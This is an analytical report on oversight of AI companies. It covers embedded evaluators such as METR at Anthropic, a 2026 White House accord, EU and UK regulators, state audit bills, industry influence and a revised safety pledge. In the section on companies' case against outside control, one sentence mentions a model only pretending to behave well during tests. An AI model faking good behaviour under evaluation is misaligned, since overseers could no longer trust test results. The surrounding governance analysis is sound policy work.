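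A company can agree to be bound by outsiders' decisions. Meta must obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, although Meta is the board's only funder and picked many of its first members. In one case the board made Meta restore an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities. The Just Security article, whose author helped found the board, recommends it as a model for AI. But restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying an AI model might cost a company billions. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would obey a similar board that ordered a delay.

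### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic began in October with six researchers from the nonprofit METR. They received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

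According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legal advice and the design of the models. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that has less access and does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

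OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and "cool off" periods. Using several organizations makes it harder to capture them all, but METR works at both companies, so a flaw in its methods could affect the oversight of both.

Some evaluators also have business ties to the industry. In 2025, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025. METR relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access, which they could withdraw.

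Six people are few for a company of 5,300. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. A small team is still more likely to catch a repeated mistake than a single bad decision. Suppose a company makes 200 safety decisions a year and the team examines 30 of them at random. The team would have a 15% chance of examining a single bad decision, but a 56% chance of examining at least one of five. Sampling works only if the evaluators, rather than the company, choose which decisions to examine.

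METR published a report on Anthropic in November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. It concluded, awkwardly for Anthropic, that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. METR used internal data and interviews with staff, and had begun the work before the embedded team arrived.

Anthropic removed a good deal from the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing the causes of the speedup would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster. That may be right, but readers can't judge it without seeing the removed material, so they have to rely on METR's opinion of the removals.

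### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
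2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

Oversight under the accord is mostly duplication, because several overseers check the same controls. The accord gives no outside overseer the power to block a release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it sets no common testing method and that the government does not appoint the auditor. The companies will agree on standards among themselves.

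A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and replace a strict one, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm, calls this arrangement a "giant loophole" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She discloses that her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

The accord says that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be early February 2027. The law firm notes that in June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release,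 and it reads the accord as a move in the opposite direction, toward letting companies police themselves.

### Public authorities

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

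The Commission both investigates companies and decides their penalties. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine, which protects companies from an overzealous Commission. This review protects the public less from a lenient one, because the court can't review a fine that the Commission never imposed.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has technical staff who test advanced models, often before release. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release, so it relies on agreements with the developers.

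American states have tried to write audits into law. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so there are no results yet. California's SB 813, in the version introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a defense against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. A developer could look for the most lenient certifier, as in Gillian Hadfield's regulatory markets. AB 1405 addresses part of that problem. Its 2025 version would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and let people report auditors for misconduct.

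### Who controls each overseer

The table compares the overseers that were already in place or that companies had promised.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it may see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Its own trustees, after Anthropic's board chose the first five | Trustees have no stake in Anthropic | Notice of major changes to the company | Nothing directly, but it can replace three directors |
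| OpenAI's safety committee | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI | OpenAI's safety tests | The release of a model |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR | Donors | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Nothing, but it can publish |
| Auditors under the accord | The company | Presumably the company | What the company agrees to show | Nothing |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | EU budget | Documents and the model itself | Sale in the EU |
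| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing |

The auditors under the accord are the least independent, because the company they audit may control everything their independence depends on. METR is more independent. Anthropic doesn't control its income and can't veto its reports, so the company would find it harder to punish METR for an honest finding. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but METR could tell the public.

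A developer can weaken an overseer by controlling just one thing the overseer depends on. Developers have no say over the British institute's staff or budget, but a developer that disliked its findings could stop sharing models with it. The Commission can demand access to a model, but it may still rely on the developer's own tests to interpret what it finds. Legal powers don't prevent this kind of soft capture unless the Commission has staff who can run the tests themselves.

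A government can also hold several kinds of power over an AI company at once, which matters if the government is the one trying to take control. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After talks broke down in February 2026, the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Just Security reports that some commentators saw this as political retaliation. Whatever the motive, the government was a customer of the company, could punish it, and was setting federal AI policy. In that dispute the company acted as a check on the government, and a regulator under the president's control would have been poorly placed to protect the company.

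### Industry influence on the rules

In the 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Agenda-setting (steering which problems governments discuss) came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (including lobbying) in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be absent or weak, or would emphasize the wrong goals. These are the opinions of a small group, collected before most of the current overseers existed, so they are better evidence of how influence might work than of how often it succeeds.

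Political spending has since grown, but the companies don't all want the same rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. It started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards. This competition may help the public if each side exposes the other's weak arguments. But rival companies can still agree to oppose rules that would hurt them all, and the competition leaves out people who don't have a political fund.

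Company support for a safety law is also hard to interpret. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. An endorsement should therefore be judged by what the final text requires. This doesn't prove that companies got the audits removed, and a company may sincerely prefer a modest law to none.

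People move between AI companies and the bodies that check them. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He left the trust in 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Two early leaders of its British counterpart, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, is one of two members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board.

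None of these moves is evidence of misconduct. Few people can test an advanced model, and most of them learned how at an AI company. The danger is that they share the company's assumptions or hope to return to it. The OpenAI evaluators' cool-off periods address the hope of returning but do little about the shared assumptions.

AI companies also fund some of the institutions that study them. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) argues that a few companies make the important decisions about AI with little review, and that the United States needs an expert federal agency to set rules for them. The article discloses that Google, Amazon and Meta donate to the Brookings Institution. The donations evidently didn't stop Brookings from publishing this sharp criticism of the industry, but outsiders can't know what an institution that depends on donors has chosen not to publish.

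### The companies' case against outside control

AI companies can reply that outsiders don't know enough to oversee them. Anthropic says an evaluator needs the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model only pretended to behave well. An official without that expertise might approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Gadinis, who is not from the industry, also says the companies know their models better than anyone else does.

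The companies themselves created much of this knowledge gap. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) observes that a researcher can buy a car, take it apart and test it using public knowledge of physics and engineering. Researchers outside the leading AI companies can't rebuild the largest models. Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements hide how the companies made them, so governments mostly know what the companies have chosen to tell them.

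Hadfield's remedy is a national register. Before offering an advanced model in a country, a developer would have to tell the government how large the model was, what data it had used, which tests it had run and what it knew about the risks. The developer wouldn't have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential, which would partly address companies' concern about secrets, and would employ experts to study it so that officials became more competent over time.

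Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work. The government could then halt a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration. But a president in a dispute with a developer could use the same power against it. A register would be safer if a court had to confirm any long suspension, though Hadfield's outline does not settle such details.

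Access and expertise are separate problems. METR had the expertise before it had access, which Anthropic provided in a few weeks by handing out computers. A government could require the same access by law, but training enough independent experts would take years. Until then, companies and regulators will compete to hire the same people.

### A promise that its author can change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the company's own safety rules. From 2023 to 2025, it committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed most of that commitment. Its chief scientist, quoted in Just Security, explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

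Such a pledge can still have some force while it lasts. It binds employees who have no power to change it, so a manager who wants to skip a test needs approval from someone more senior. It also gives outsiders a written standard, and critics noticed the change because they could compare the two versions. California's SB 53 adds some legal force by requiring a large developer to follow its published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

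The pledge could not bind Anthropic's board, because the board had the power to amend it. The 2024 version of the policy required the board to consult the trust about changes but did not require the trust's consent. The trust could have objected, as Axon's ethics board did, but it could have kept the pledge in place only by replacing directors.

Suppose breaking a promise to pause would cost a company $3 billion in lost trust. The company will keep the promise if it is ahead of its rivals and a pause would cost it $1 billion in sales, but will break the promise or rewrite it first if a rival is about to overtake it and a pause would cost $5 billion. A self-imposed rule is therefore least reliable when competition is fiercest, which may also be when companies take the most risks. The chief scientist's explanation fits this reasoning. It also supports a law that binds every developer, because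 a pause costs a company less if its rivals have to pause too.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not yield to business or political pressure. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives him some legal protection, because the company has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable work. The directors may therefore choose safety over profit, but the warning doesn't require them to.
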